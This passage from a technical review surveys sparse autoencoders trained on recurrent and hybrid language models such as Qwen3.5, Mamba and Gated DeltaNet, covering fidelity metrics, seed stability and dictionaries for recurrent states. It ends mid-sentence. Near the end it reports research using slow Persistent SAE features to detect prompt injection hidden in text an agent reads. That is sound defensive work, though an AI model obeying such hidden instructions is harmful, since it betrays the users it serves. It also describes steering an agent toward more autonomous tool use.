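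The training text came from the company's pretraining data. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the number of tokens or the learning rate, so outsiders can use the dictionaries but can't reproduce them.

The paper demonstrates many applications but doesn't explicitly run any of them on a Qwen3.5 model. Its experiments on steering, toxicity detection, synthetic safety data and reinforcement learning all use Qwen3. An experiment on preventing unwanted language switching also includes Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. An analysis of benchmark overlap does not name its model. The paper also doesn't discuss recurrent layers. Its evidence that the features are useful therefore comes from transformers and may not hold for the hybrid dictionaries in the same release.

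### Two applications to Qwen3.5

Yap trained nine TopK SAEs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to steer its behavior as an agent that carries out tasks by calling tools such as web search. Eight form four pairs, one at each of four depths, with one SAE after a Gated DeltaNet layer and the other after the attention layer that follows it. The ninth was trained to test a different position within the same group of layers. The two earliest dictionaries have 8,192 features and the other seven 16,384, while $k$ falls from 128 in the early layers to 64 in the later ones. The training text consists of chat conversations and synthetic examples of tool use.

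The pairs can't isolate what a recurrent layer contributes, because the residual stream is a running sum. After layer 22, counting from zero, the stream contains the outputs of 18 recurrent layers and five attention layers, and layer 23 adds one more output. A feature in the dictionary for layer 22 may therefore represent something a much earlier attention layer retrieved. To attribute a feature to one layer, a researcher would need to train a dictionary on that layer's output or trace the feature's causes with interventions.

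Yap used the dictionaries to construct steering vectors. For five traits, such as autonomy, Yap generated pairs of prompts that encourage or discourage the behaviour, and encoded the model's activations with the SAEs. A linear probe then learned a weight $w_i$ for each feature to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Multiplying these weights by the decoder gives a vector for the residual stream:

$$v=W_{\text{dec}}\,w .$$

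Yap adds $v$ directly instead of amplifying features inside the SAE, because a TopK encoder discards every feature outside the top $k$, so a small boost to an inactive feature often has no effect. In 50 simulated tasks, adding the autonomy vector at double strength raised the average number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, from 0.30 to 2.10.

This shows that the vector changes behaviour, but not that the dictionary was necessary. A simpler steering vector, computed directly from the residual stream as a difference of average activations like the one Paulo and colleagues used, might have worked just as well. Yap lists the lack of this comparison as a limitation.

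In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what an SAE should be trained to predict. They trained five kinds of dictionary on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features. They used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch. With $k=128$ and 1,000 inputs, it keeps the 128,000 largest activations, so individual inputs can have more or fewer than 128 active features.

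Two of the five kinds of dictionary encode one token at a time, and the other three encode the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 consecutive tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. Cross-Chunk is meant to favour features for the subject of a passage, because neighbouring passages often share a subject but not their exact wording.

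The team tested the dictionaries on several tasks:

- **Retrieval.** Given one chunk, the task was to find its neighbour among chunks of the same length, where the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level dictionary.
- **Detecting reasoning.** Mean-Chunk features recognised 66% of passages in which a writer abandons one plan for another, even after the team had removed cue words such as "wait". Both token-level dictionaries recognised under 5%.
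- **Steering.** Mean-Chunk features also had the highest average score for moving generated text towards a feature's concept while keeping it coherent.

These results show that residual-stream dictionaries for a hybrid model can support practical tasks, but not whether the hybrid architecture helps or hinders, because all five dictionaries were trained on the same model.

### What carries over from transformers and what needs care

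The encoder, decoder, initialisation and remedies for dead features need no change for a recurrent model. The Qwen team used the same pipeline for its transformers and hybrids, and Wang and colleagues used the same number of features and the same learning rate for Mamba and Pythia. Settings vary widely between teams, and only two of the five recipes below include the amount of text used.

| Recipe | Layers covered | Sparsity | Training tokens | Learning rate |
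|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Mamba-130M | All 24 | L1 | Not stated | 0.0008 |
| Nagaraj and colleagues, Mamba-130M | One | L1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3.5 | All | TopK, 50 or 100 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Yap, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Nine of 40 | TopK, 64 to 128 | 200 million | 0.000008 to 0.00003 |
| *Beyond Token Scale*, Qwen3.5-9B | One of 32 | BatchTopK, 128 | 1 billion | 0.0001 at its peak |

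With an L1 penalty, the scale of the activations affects how sparse the dictionary becomes. Suppose that one model's residual vectors are $s$ times as long as another's but otherwise identical. An SAE with correspondingly larger feature values then has the loss

$$s^2\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda s\lVert z\rVert_1=s^2\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{s}\lVert z\rVert_1\Big).$$

Doubling the length of the vectors therefore has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. If Mamba and Pythia have residual vectors of different lengths, using the same $\lambda$ for both produces dictionaries with different L0. The same applies to different layers of one model. Researchers can rescale the activations before training or tune $\lambda$ for each layer. TopK avoids the problem because it fixes L0, but scale can still affect optimisation. For this reason, Yap lowered the learning rate in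 layers with larger activations. *Beyond Token Scale* multiplies all activations by a fixed factor before encoding them.

The length of the training texts also matters, because a recurrent layer's output depends on how much its state already holds. In a Gated DeltaNet head with 128-dimensional keys, for example, stored values can start to interfere once a text is longer than 128 tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* runs each chunk through the model separately so that no chunk can influence its neighbour. The recurrent state therefore starts empty each time, and a chunk of 32 or 64 tokens never fills it. A dictionary trained on such short texts, or on documents cut at 1,024 tokens, may work less well on activations from late in a long document.

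Researchers often pack several documents into one sequence to save computation. In an attention layer, a mask can keep tokens from attending to earlier documents. A recurrent layer has no such mask and carries its state from one document into the next unless the software resets it. Without a reset, some features could reflect the previous document, and a person who reads only the current one would mislabel them.

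Extreme norms are a further risk, and in a recurrent model they can arise inside the layer. *Jamba* (2024) describes a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers that trained smoothly at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. In a version with 52 billion total parameters, the training loss spiked suddenly, and the developers traced the spikes to large activations inside the Mamba layers. They stopped the spikes by applying RMSNorm to those activations, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. This finding applies most directly to dictionaries trained on sites inside the layer, such as the state input. The Qwen3.5 dictionaries can't show whether the residual stream of a large Mamba hybrid has the same problem, because those models use Gated DeltaNet instead of Mamba. Measuring the norms at the chosen site before training a dictionary on such a hybrid would show whether the activations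 need to be filtered or rescaled.

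## Are these dictionaries as faithful and interpretable as those of transformers?

The published figures aren't yet enough to answer this question. Wang and colleagues, Nagaraj and colleagues and *Qwen-Scope* each work with dictionaries for both a transformer and a recurrent or hybrid model, but their descriptions of these dictionaries include no figures for variance explained or loss recovered for either kind of model. The evidence on interpretability is also limited, because the only systematic ratings cover Pythia's features and not Mamba's.

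### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of dictionaries uses language models that learned from the same text and predict new text about equally well. Otherwise, the dictionaries can differ for reasons unrelated to recurrence. A better model may distinguish more concepts, which may make its activations harder to reconstruct. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to model quality. Pythia-160M, for example, has about 30 million extra parameters because it uses separate tables of token vectors for input and output.

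The dictionaries should also come from the same relative depth, because block 12 is the last one in Pythia-160M but only the halfway point in Mamba-130M. The number of features per residual dimension, the L0, and the amount and kind of training text should match, since a wider dictionary, more active features or longer training can each reduce reconstruction error.

Even then, one dictionary per model is not enough. If one dictionary explains 85% of the variance with 60 active features and another explains 88% with 90, neither is clearly better. Researchers therefore train dictionaries at several sparsity levels and plot the error against the number of active features (L0). *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) does this for the transformer Gemma-2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 features for the twelfth layer, a billion training tokens, and $k$ of 32, 64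 and 128. Comparing architectures requires one such curve for each model, with everything else equal. No such pair has turned up for a recurrent model and a transformer.

### Why loss recovered is not enough

Suppose that a model has a loss of 3.2 on some text, 3.4 when it runs on a dictionary's reconstructions, and 10.0 when the activation is zero. The loss recovered is

$$\frac{10.0-3.4}{10.0-3.2}=\frac{6.6}{6.8}\approx 97\%.$$

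The added loss is 0.2, so the model assigns the correct next token about 18% less probability on (geometric) average. A second model with the same losses of 3.2 and 3.4, but a loss of only 7.0 when the activation is set to zero, would score 95%, even though its dictionary adds the same loss. Its score would be lower only because zeroing the activation raises its loss less.

Mamba's design gives a reason to expect such differences. If the residual vector is zero, each block's gate is also zero and the block adds nothing. If a researcher zeroes the residual stream at every position, it therefore stays zero through all later blocks. As long as the normalisation and output layers add no constants, the model then gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss is $\ln 50{,}000\approx 10.8$, regardless of the layer at which the stream was zeroed.

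Pythia's layers contain learned constants, so the model can still make a fixed guess after zeroing. That guess may be worse than a uniform one, or better if, for example, it favours common words. So the same percentage can mean different amounts of damage in Mamba and Pythia. Added loss avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the zeroed model. It still requires a common unit, so if two models split text into different tokens, researchers should measure loss per character or byte.

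Added loss is also hard to compare between sites. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2 transformers, reports consistently higher added loss for the residual stream than for the outputs of attention and MLP layers. The paper attributes this to the stream carrying all information from earlier layers, whereas a single layer's output is usually a small part of the stream. A dictionary for the output of one Mamba layer could therefore look more faithful than a residual-stream dictionary for Pythia just because it was trained at a different site.

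A dictionary can explain more variance and still add more loss. *ReSAE* (2026) compares ordinary dictionaries for Pythia-1.4B with others whose training data excludes the linearly predictable part of each activation. The second kind explained less variance but preserved the model's predictions better when the researchers replaced activations at several layers at once. Comparisons between architectures should therefore include variance explained, added loss and L0.

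### What the papers report

The table shows what the three papers state about their dictionaries. Its columns cover Wang and colleagues' models, Nagaraj and colleagues' models, and one of several possible pairs from *Qwen-Scope*.

| | Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M | Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M | Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | All layers, so depths can match | 54% and 67% | All layers, so depths can match |
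| Residual width | 768 in both | 768 and 512 | 4,096 in both |
| Features per dictionary | 24,576 in both | 12,288 and 32,768 | 65,536 in both |
| L0 | Not given | Not given | 50 or 100 in both |
| Variance explained | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Loss recovered | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Dead features | Not given | Not given | "Negligible" in almost all, no counts |

Yap and *Beyond Token Scale* also give the sparsity of their Qwen3.5 dictionaries, but neither study pairs them with a transformer.

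The final version of Wang and colleagues' paper (ICLR 2025) adds the penalty weight missing from the 2024 version, which was 0.0002 in the main experiments. The team also trained dictionaries with weights of 0.0001 and 0.0004. Reporting L0 and error at all three weights would have given a three-point sparsity curve for each model, but the paper reports only how well the features of one model match those of the other. It also reports only this match for its additional experiments, including those with twice as many features, with TopK, and with models of 2.8 billion parameters.

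The team also suggests that a poorer SAE may explain an irregularity in how Pythia's last layer matches Mamba's layers, and offers a similar explanation for RWKV's weaker match. Fidelity figures for each dictionary would help test both explanations.

### Near-matched pairs in Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* has the best material for a fair comparison. It includes three pairs of models, each a transformer and a hybrid with the same residual width and dictionary sizes.

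| Transformer | Hybrid | Layers | Residual width | Features per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B | 28 and 24 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 36 and 32 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48 and 40 | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48 and 40 | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 |

All six are base models, and the Qwen team trained all the dictionaries with one pipeline. The layer counts differ within each pair, but the layers line up exactly at every quarter of the depth. For instance, layer 18 of Qwen3-8B is at the same relative depth as layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B. A researcher could run both models on the same text, insert the reconstructions at these layers, and record the variance explained and the added loss. For the first two pairs, this would give measurements for each model at two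 sparsity levels, an L0 of 50 and an L0 of 100.

Architecture would still not be the only difference. The hybrids have fewer layers but, judging by their names, slightly more parameters. They also belong to a later generation of models, and developers usually change the pretraining data and methods between generations. The paper doesn't state whether the dictionaries were all trained on the same amount of text. And because the hybrids keep some attention layers, the comparison could at most measure the effect of replacing part of the attention with recurrence.

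The extremely long activation vectors that the Qwen team filtered out of the training data also complicate the comparison, because they were most common in the transformers of the first two pairs. If an evaluation includes these vectors, they can dominate the variance explained. For example, a text might have 999 ordinary activations at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and one outlier at a squared distance of 10,000. A dictionary that misses 20% of the ordinary variance would explain 98% of the total variance if it reconstructed the outlier perfectly, but only 7% if it output the mean for the outlier instead.

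An evaluation should therefore exclude the outliers in both models, state how many tokens this removes, and apply the same rule when it measures added loss. Otherwise, the hybrids might seem to have better dictionaries only because they have fewer outliers. The use of attention throughout the model does not by itself explain the outliers, since Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a transformer and the team does not name it among the most affected models.

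### Are the features interpretable?

A faithful dictionary can still have features that nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues therefore also test whether a dictionary contains features for concepts they chose in advance, whether simple explanations based on token patterns predict when a feature fires, and whether removing a feature changes only a few of the model's output scores. A higher L0 made the explanations worse but improved results on the other two tests. If two dictionaries differ in L0, which one seems more interpretable could therefore depend on the test.

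Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was and how consistently its text samples fitted a single pattern. GPT-4o received the ten samples with the strongest activations, each 17 tokens long, and the activation value at every token. The team reports these scores only for Pythia features, because they used the scores to study which Pythia features have close matches in other models. For Mamba, they give no scores, only GPT-4o's descriptions of a few matched features, such as one for the phrase "more or less". They chose these examples to illustrate different degrees of matching, so the examples don't show how interpretable a typical Mamba feature is.

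Even for Pythia, GPT-4o's scores are only weakly related to human judgement. Human experts rated 64 features for complexity and 32 for consistency, and GPT-4o's scores accounted for 29% of the variation in the complexity ratings and 17% in the consistency ratings. Running the same procedure on Mamba's features would allow a comparison of the two models, but a small difference in average scores would mean little without a better check against human judgement.

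Nagaraj and colleagues propose that Mamba's limited memory forces some unrelated patterns into one feature. Their evidence is a single pair of features, one from Pythia and one from Mamba. The Pythia feature fires on the line break after a time such as "5:00" in Wikipedia tables. Its closest counterpart in Mamba fires on these table entries too, but also on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitalised fragments of foreign words. The researchers call the Mamba feature a "junk drawer" and say they don't know whether this happens generally.

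The smaller size of the Mamba dictionary could explain this pair just as well. The researchers argue that the structure of the Mamba feature suggests the architecture is the cause, but they didn't train a larger Mamba dictionary to check. They also picked the pair from the few Mamba features without a close Pythia match, so it isn't representative. Another feature from that small group is as specific as the Pythia feature, firing only on the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles.

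### How much a dictionary depends on its random seed

Conclusions from a single dictionary are also limited because another training run may produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

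The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

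The overlap depended on the training setup:

- **Size.** Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. With 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the fraction was 30%.
- **Sparsity.** Raising $k$ in a TopK dictionary lowered the overlap.
- **Training time.** Longer training raised it.
- **Method.** Dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity.

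Many of the unshared features were also interpretable. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation separated 100 texts on which the feature fired from 100 on which it did not. Shared features scored higher on average, but one unshared feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of a maximum of 1, although its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

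They studied only transformers, and mostly the outputs of MLP layers, so their percentages may not hold for the residual streams of recurrent models. Still, their results on method and dictionary size suggest that the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries could depend heavily on the random seed, because they are large and use TopK. The smaller L1 dictionaries of Wang and colleagues are probably more stable.

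Wang and colleagues also found that retraining a dictionary does not reproduce all of its features exactly. They trained a second set of dictionaries on Pythia and computed, for each original feature, the highest correlation between its activations and those of any feature in the new set. The average was 0.806 for L1 dictionaries and 0.726 for TopK, though without L0 figures it's unclear how much of this gap comes from sparsity. They did not report this check for Mamba. A feature found only in the Pythia dictionaries may therefore reflect a real difference between the models, or a second training run on Mamba might have found it too.

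## How can a dictionary be trained on the recurrent state?

The simplest approach is to flatten the state matrix into a vector and train an ordinary SAE on it. For a Gated DeltaNet head with a 128-by-128 state, the vector has 16,384 numbers, and so does each decoder atom. A dictionary of 2,048 atoms has about 67 million parameters, counting the encoder. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest Qwen3.5 model that Young studies, dictionaries of this size for the 16 heads of a single layer would need about 1.07 billion parameters, more than the language model has.

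Young's method, WriteSAE, instead makes each atom the outer product of two 128-number vectors, the same form as a write to the state, so each atom needs only 256 decoder numbers.

### A 2-by-2 example

Suppose that a head has a 2-by-2 state, and a token arrives with value $(1,2)$ and key $(3,1)$. Its write is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

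The second row is twice the first. In any outer product, all rows are multiples of a single row. A second token with value $(1,0)$ and key $(0,1)$ then adds 1 to the top right corner. If nothing decays, the state becomes

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\6&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

These rows are not multiples of each other, so no rank-1 atom can reproduce the state alone. A flat dictionary could store the whole matrix as one atom, whereas a rank-1 dictionary needs at least two. The two writes would work, but so would other pairs, such as

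$$\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the right are outer products, but the head wrote neither of them. Restricting atoms to outer products therefore doesn't ensure that they match actual writes. Training can favour the actual writes only if they recur in many states, in different combinations.

### How WriteSAE works

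WriteSAE first subtracts the average state $\bar S$, so the atoms only have to describe how states differ from it. An encoder computes a coefficient for each atom, and TopK keeps the 32 largest. The decoder then rebuilds the state as

$$\hat S_t=\bar S+\sum_i a_{t,i}\,v_iw_i^{\top},$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the coefficient of atom $i$. In the matrix orientation used here, $v_i$ is the value side of the atom and $w_i$ the key side. Both have length 1.

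Young compares two main types of encoder. A dense encoder has a separate weight for each of the 16,384 state entries. A bilinear encoder has only two vectors per atom, $p_i$ and $r_i$, and computes

$$a_{t,i}=p_i^{\top}(S_t-\bar S)\,r_i .$$

The head would return $(S_t-\bar S)\,r_i$ for the query $r_i$ if its state were $S_t-\bar S$, and $p_i$ measures how much of that result points in one direction. With rank-1 atoms, the bilinear encoder reduces the dictionary for one head from 34 million parameters to about 1.07 million. Young uses the name WriteSAE for both versions, so a figure reported under that name may refer to either.

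Young ran 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens through Qwen3.5-0.8B and recorded about 5 million states per head. The passages came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Young trained the dictionaries on 80% of the states for 20 epochs and kept the rest for validation.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus 0.01 times an auxiliary loss for dead atoms, like that of Gao and colleagues. The auxiliary loss applies to up to 256 atoms that have been inactive for 100 training steps. Every 250 steps, the procedure also reinitialises atoms that are still inactive. Leaving out either the auxiliary loss or the reinitialisation roughly doubled the share of dead atoms.

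Residual-stream dictionaries usually have more features than the activation has dimensions, but WriteSAE has only one atom for every eight numbers in the state. The dictionary may still be large enough, because the states vary in relatively few directions. In one set of states, Young measured the effective rank, a rough count of the directions that contain most of the variation, at about 70 to 75.

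### Reconstruction error

The table shows the mean squared error on validation states in units of $10^{-5}$, averaged over 16 heads and three random seeds.

| Encoder | Decoder atoms | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Flat | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Dense | Rank-1 | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
| Bilinear | Rank-1 | 4.07 | 3.09 | 54.0 |
| Bilinear | Flat | 3.93 | 3.35 | 39.0 |
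| Bilinear, same vectors as decoder | Rank-1 | 7.63 | 5.98 | 80.5 |

With a dense encoder, switching from flat to rank-1 atoms raises the error by 8% at layer 1, 4% at layer 9 and 75% at layer 17. Young relates these differences to how strongly a single direction dominates the state. Any matrix is a sum of mutually perpendicular outer products whose sizes are its singular values. For the state, the largest is about 12 times the second at layer 1, 6.8 times at layer 9 and 3.0 times at layer 17.

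With 32 active rank-1 atoms, a reconstruction can have a rank of up to 32, so it can represent many directions. But a flat atom can store a recurring combination of many outer products, while a rank-1 dictionary needs a separate active atom for each one. This is a greater disadvantage when the state is spread over many directions. The relationship is only approximate and is based on three layers. Rank-1 atoms lose less accuracy at layer 9 than at layer 1, even though the leading direction is less dominant at layer 9.

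The encoder also affects the error. With rank-1 atoms, the bilinear encoder's error exceeds the dense encoder's by 44% at layer 1, 15% at layer 9 and 2% at layer 17. Young still uses the bilinear encoder for some experiments because each of its coefficients measures one rank-1 direction in the state, which makes an atom's activity easier to interpret.

At layer 9, the bilinear encoder does better with rank-1 atoms than with flat ones. A flat decoder can represent every rank-1 atom, so the difference must come from how well the dictionaries trained or generalised to new states, not from a lack of capacity.

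These errors are in the raw units of the state and don't measure what fraction of its variance a dictionary explains. The high values at layer 17 may therefore partly reflect larger numbers in that layer's states. The errors also vary greatly within a layer. In a separate comparison at layer 9, rank-1 errors ranged from $0.05\times10^{-5}$ to $2.17\times10^{-5}$, with the highest for head 4, which Young studies in most detail. Using rank-2 atoms there lowered the average error by only 3%.

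### How many atoms are active

The main dictionary for layer 9, head 4 uses a bilinear encoder and BatchTopK. Of its 2,048 atoms, 316 are live and 1,732 (85%) are inactive. Young also reports that only 32% of atoms are dead with the bilinear encoder, compared with 80% for flat dictionaries. The 32% doesn't contradict the 85%, because it summarises a sweep of 720 training runs rather than one dictionary. But at a 32% rate, the main dictionary would have about 1,390 live atoms, more than four times as many as it has.

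Young's other experiments show how strongly the rate depends on training.

| Runs | Flat | Dense encoder, rank-1 | Bilinear, rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720-run sweep | 80% dead | Not given | 32% dead |
| 500,000 states per head, 20 passes | 86.6% | 83.6% | 93.3% |
| 5 million states per head, 200 passes | 93.4% | 94.0% | 85.8% |
| Main dictionary, layer 9, head 4 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 84.6% |

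The bilinear encoder has the most dead atoms in the second row and the fewest in the third, so its advantage in the sweep doesn't hold for every amount of training. The number of live atoms can also vary between experiments on the same head. Another experiment on head 4, also with 32 active atoms per state, produced only 173 live atoms.

Young also trained a dictionary with JumpReLU, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Only 16 of the dictionary's atoms are dead, but about 1,142, or 56%, are active at once, so it is hardly sparse. Its error is lower than BatchTopK's ($0.57\times10^{-5}$ against $2.17\times10^{-5}$), but with so many atoms active, that is not evidence of a better dictionary.

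The comparison also conflicts with Young's conclusion that the encoder, not the sparsity method, controls the number of live atoms. Both dictionaries have bilinear encoders, yet one has 16 dead atoms and the other 1,732. A third method, the Gated SAE, failed in all three versions Young tried. In one, every atom became inactive during the first pass through the data.

### Registers and bundles

Young sorts live atoms by how closely they resemble the model's writes. For each atom, Young takes the median cosine similarity between the atom and the write across all tokens where the atom fires. Atoms with a median of at least 0.05 are "registers", and the rest are "bundles". The main dictionary has 222 registers and 94 bundles. The exact threshold matters little, since raising it from 0.02 to 0.10 only reduces the number of registers from 243 to 221.

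Even registers resemble the writes only moderately. Their typical cosine with the write is 0.262, so a register's direction accounts for only about 7% of the write's squared length. This is still far above chance, since two random outer products of this size typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.008. The typical bundle has a cosine of 0.009, about the same as a random atom.

Some registers seem to have a recognisable role. Young labels one as responding to proper nouns and another, which fires on 5.24% of validation tokens, as responding to delimiters. The atom with the highest cosine, 0.985, fires on only about one token in 2,000, so it is weak evidence of how the dictionary usually works.

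Young repeated the analysis on other models, using 2,048 atoms each time. The table shows one head per model. The Qwen dictionaries have 32 active atoms, the Mamba-2 dictionary 64 and the DeltaNet dictionary 128.

| Model and head | Registers | Bundles | Inactive | Median cosine of registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9, head 4 | 222 | 94 | 1,732 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12, head 8 | 220 | 23 | 1,805 | 0.152 |
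| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 32, head 16 | 147 | 73 | 1,828 | 0.085 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24, head 0 | 217 | 1,831 | 0 | 0.058 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B, layer 12, head 8 | 6 | 425 | 1,617 | 0.997 |

Registers appear in all these dictionaries, but they resemble the writes less closely in the larger Qwen models. In the 27B model, a typical register accounts for less than 1% of the write's squared length. Model size may not be the only cause, because the heads also come from different layers. In Mamba-2, the typical register barely passes the threshold.

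### Few atoms recur across seeds

When Young retrained the dictionary with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of atoms had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. But the methods differ in several ways that make the state dictionaries look less stable in this comparison.

One is the similarity threshold, which was 0.7 in the Pythia experiments. A cosine of 0.9 is especially demanding for rank-1 atoms, because the cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines on each side:

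$$\cos\!\big(v_iw_i^{\top},\,v_jw_j^{\top}\big)=\cos(v_i,v_j)\,\cos(w_i,w_j).$$

If both sides match equally well, each needs a cosine of about 0.95. Young's seed sets the starting weights and also selects which 80% of the states are used for training, while Paulo and Belrose kept the data fixed. If the 1% is calculated over all 2,048 atoms, including dead ones, the rate could hardly exceed 15%, the share of atoms that are live in the main dictionary.

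A label such as "proper-noun register" describes an atom from one training run, and the next run will probably not contain the same atom. Young finds that the division into registers and bundles does recur across seeds, so the evidence for these two classes is stronger than the evidence for any individual atom.

### Trained on states, interpreted as writes

WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated state, but Young interprets its atoms as single writes. This affects when an atom fires. In a layer that has decay but no erasure, and starts from an empty state, the state is

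$$S_t=\sum_{s\le t}g_{s,t}\,v_sk_s^{\top},$$

where $g_{s,t}$ is the product of the decays between tokens $s$ and $t$. Apart from a constant due to the average state, the bilinear coefficient of atom $i$ is then

$$p_i^{\top}S_tr_i=\sum_{s\le t}g_{s,t}\,(p_i^{\top}v_s)(k_s^{\top}r_i).$$

Every earlier write can contribute, so an atom may fire at a token whose own write is entirely different.

The training loss also favors atoms that represent old content. When decay is slow, the newest write is a small part of the state, so the dictionary can reach a low error even if it reconstructs that write badly.

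The problem is clear in DeltaNet because it has no decay. In the head that Young tested, one direction, which combines writes from the whole text, contains 97.8% of the state's variance. The six registers have a cosine of 0.997 with the writes, yet atoms from this head did no better than chance when Young used them to replace individual writes.

Replacement was also at chance in the Qwen3.5-4B head, although its dictionary had a lower reconstruction error than the one for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young concludes that insufficient training did not cause the failure and that reconstructing the state and matching its writes have become separate goals. The second conclusion is plausible, but the lower error doesn't rule out poor training, because the errors are in raw units and the larger model's states may contain smaller numbers.

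To make recurrent models faster, *SPARE* (2026) compresses each state into a smaller matrix $C_t$, using a fixed projection $P$ so that $S_t\approx C_tP^{\top}$. The model has to keep reading from and writing to $C_t$, so approximating one state accurately isn't enough. Similarly, a state dictionary could have a low error at every token without identifying the writes that move the state from one token to the next.

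Young proposes a training objective that directly rewards atoms for matching the writes. The writes are easy to collect because a Gated DeltaNet layer computes one, $\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$, at every token. But a dictionary trained only on writes would not show what the state retains, so it would need a way to track how long each write lasts.

### Features that last over time

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give each feature its own memory and, unlike WriteSAE, separate new activity from retained activity. They tested the method on the residual streams of transformers, mainly Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, rather than on recurrent states.

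They first examined ordinary SAEs. After a feature fired, the residual stream stayed partly aligned with its direction at later tokens. This alignment faded more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from sentences of unrelated documents. Such persistence is therefore not unique to recurrent models, and an SAE that encodes each token separately cannot represent it explicitly.

In a Persistent SAE, the encoder produces a sparse activation $a_{t,j}$ for each feature at each token. The feature adds it to a running value,

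$$h_{t,j}=\lambda_j h_{t-1,j}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{t,j},$$

and the decoder reconstructs the residual vector from $h_t$. Training sets $\lambda_j$ separately for each feature, with a maximum of 0.999. At 0.95, half of a feature's value is gone after about 14 tokens without new activity. At 0.999 this takes about 690 tokens, longer than the 256-token sequences used in training.

Persistent SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries. They explained 93% of the variance in Pythia, compared with 94% for the ordinary dictionaries, and both kinds explained 73% in Gemma. The Persistent SAE has an advantage because its decoder can use values left over from earlier tokens as well as the roughly 20 new activations. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 values per token, its reconstruction remained within the range of the ordinary dictionaries.

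Most features learned to fade quickly. The running values of the slowest 1% identified the subject of a passage almost as well as features chosen using subject labels, but they were harder to explain from individual tokens. When scored on how well a written explanation predicted their activity (higher is better), slow features got 0.84 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the fastest half.

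The researchers also tested whether slow features could help detect prompt injection, in which someone hides a malicious instruction in text that an AI agent reads. They ran records of agents' tasks through Gemma and trained a linear probe to detect the instruction at the end of the untrusted text. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow features still contained a clearer signal than the fast features or ordinary SAEs.

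A similar approach could connect writes to states in a recurrent layer. Suppose that a dictionary describes each Mamba-2 write as a sparse sum, $v_tk_t^{\top}=\sum_i a_{t,i}v_iw_i^{\top}$. Starting from an empty state, the layer's update then gives

$$S_t=\sum_i h_{t,i}\,v_iw_i^{\top},\qquad h_{t,i}=\alpha_t h_{t-1,i}+a_{t,i}.$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ describes what the current token writes to memory, and $h_{t,i}$ describes what remains there. The model already supplies the decay $\alpha_t$, so the dictionary would not have to learn it.

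Gated DeltaNet is more difficult because of its delta rule. Decay only shrinks an atom, but erasing along a key $k_t$ turns $v_iw_i^{\top}$ into

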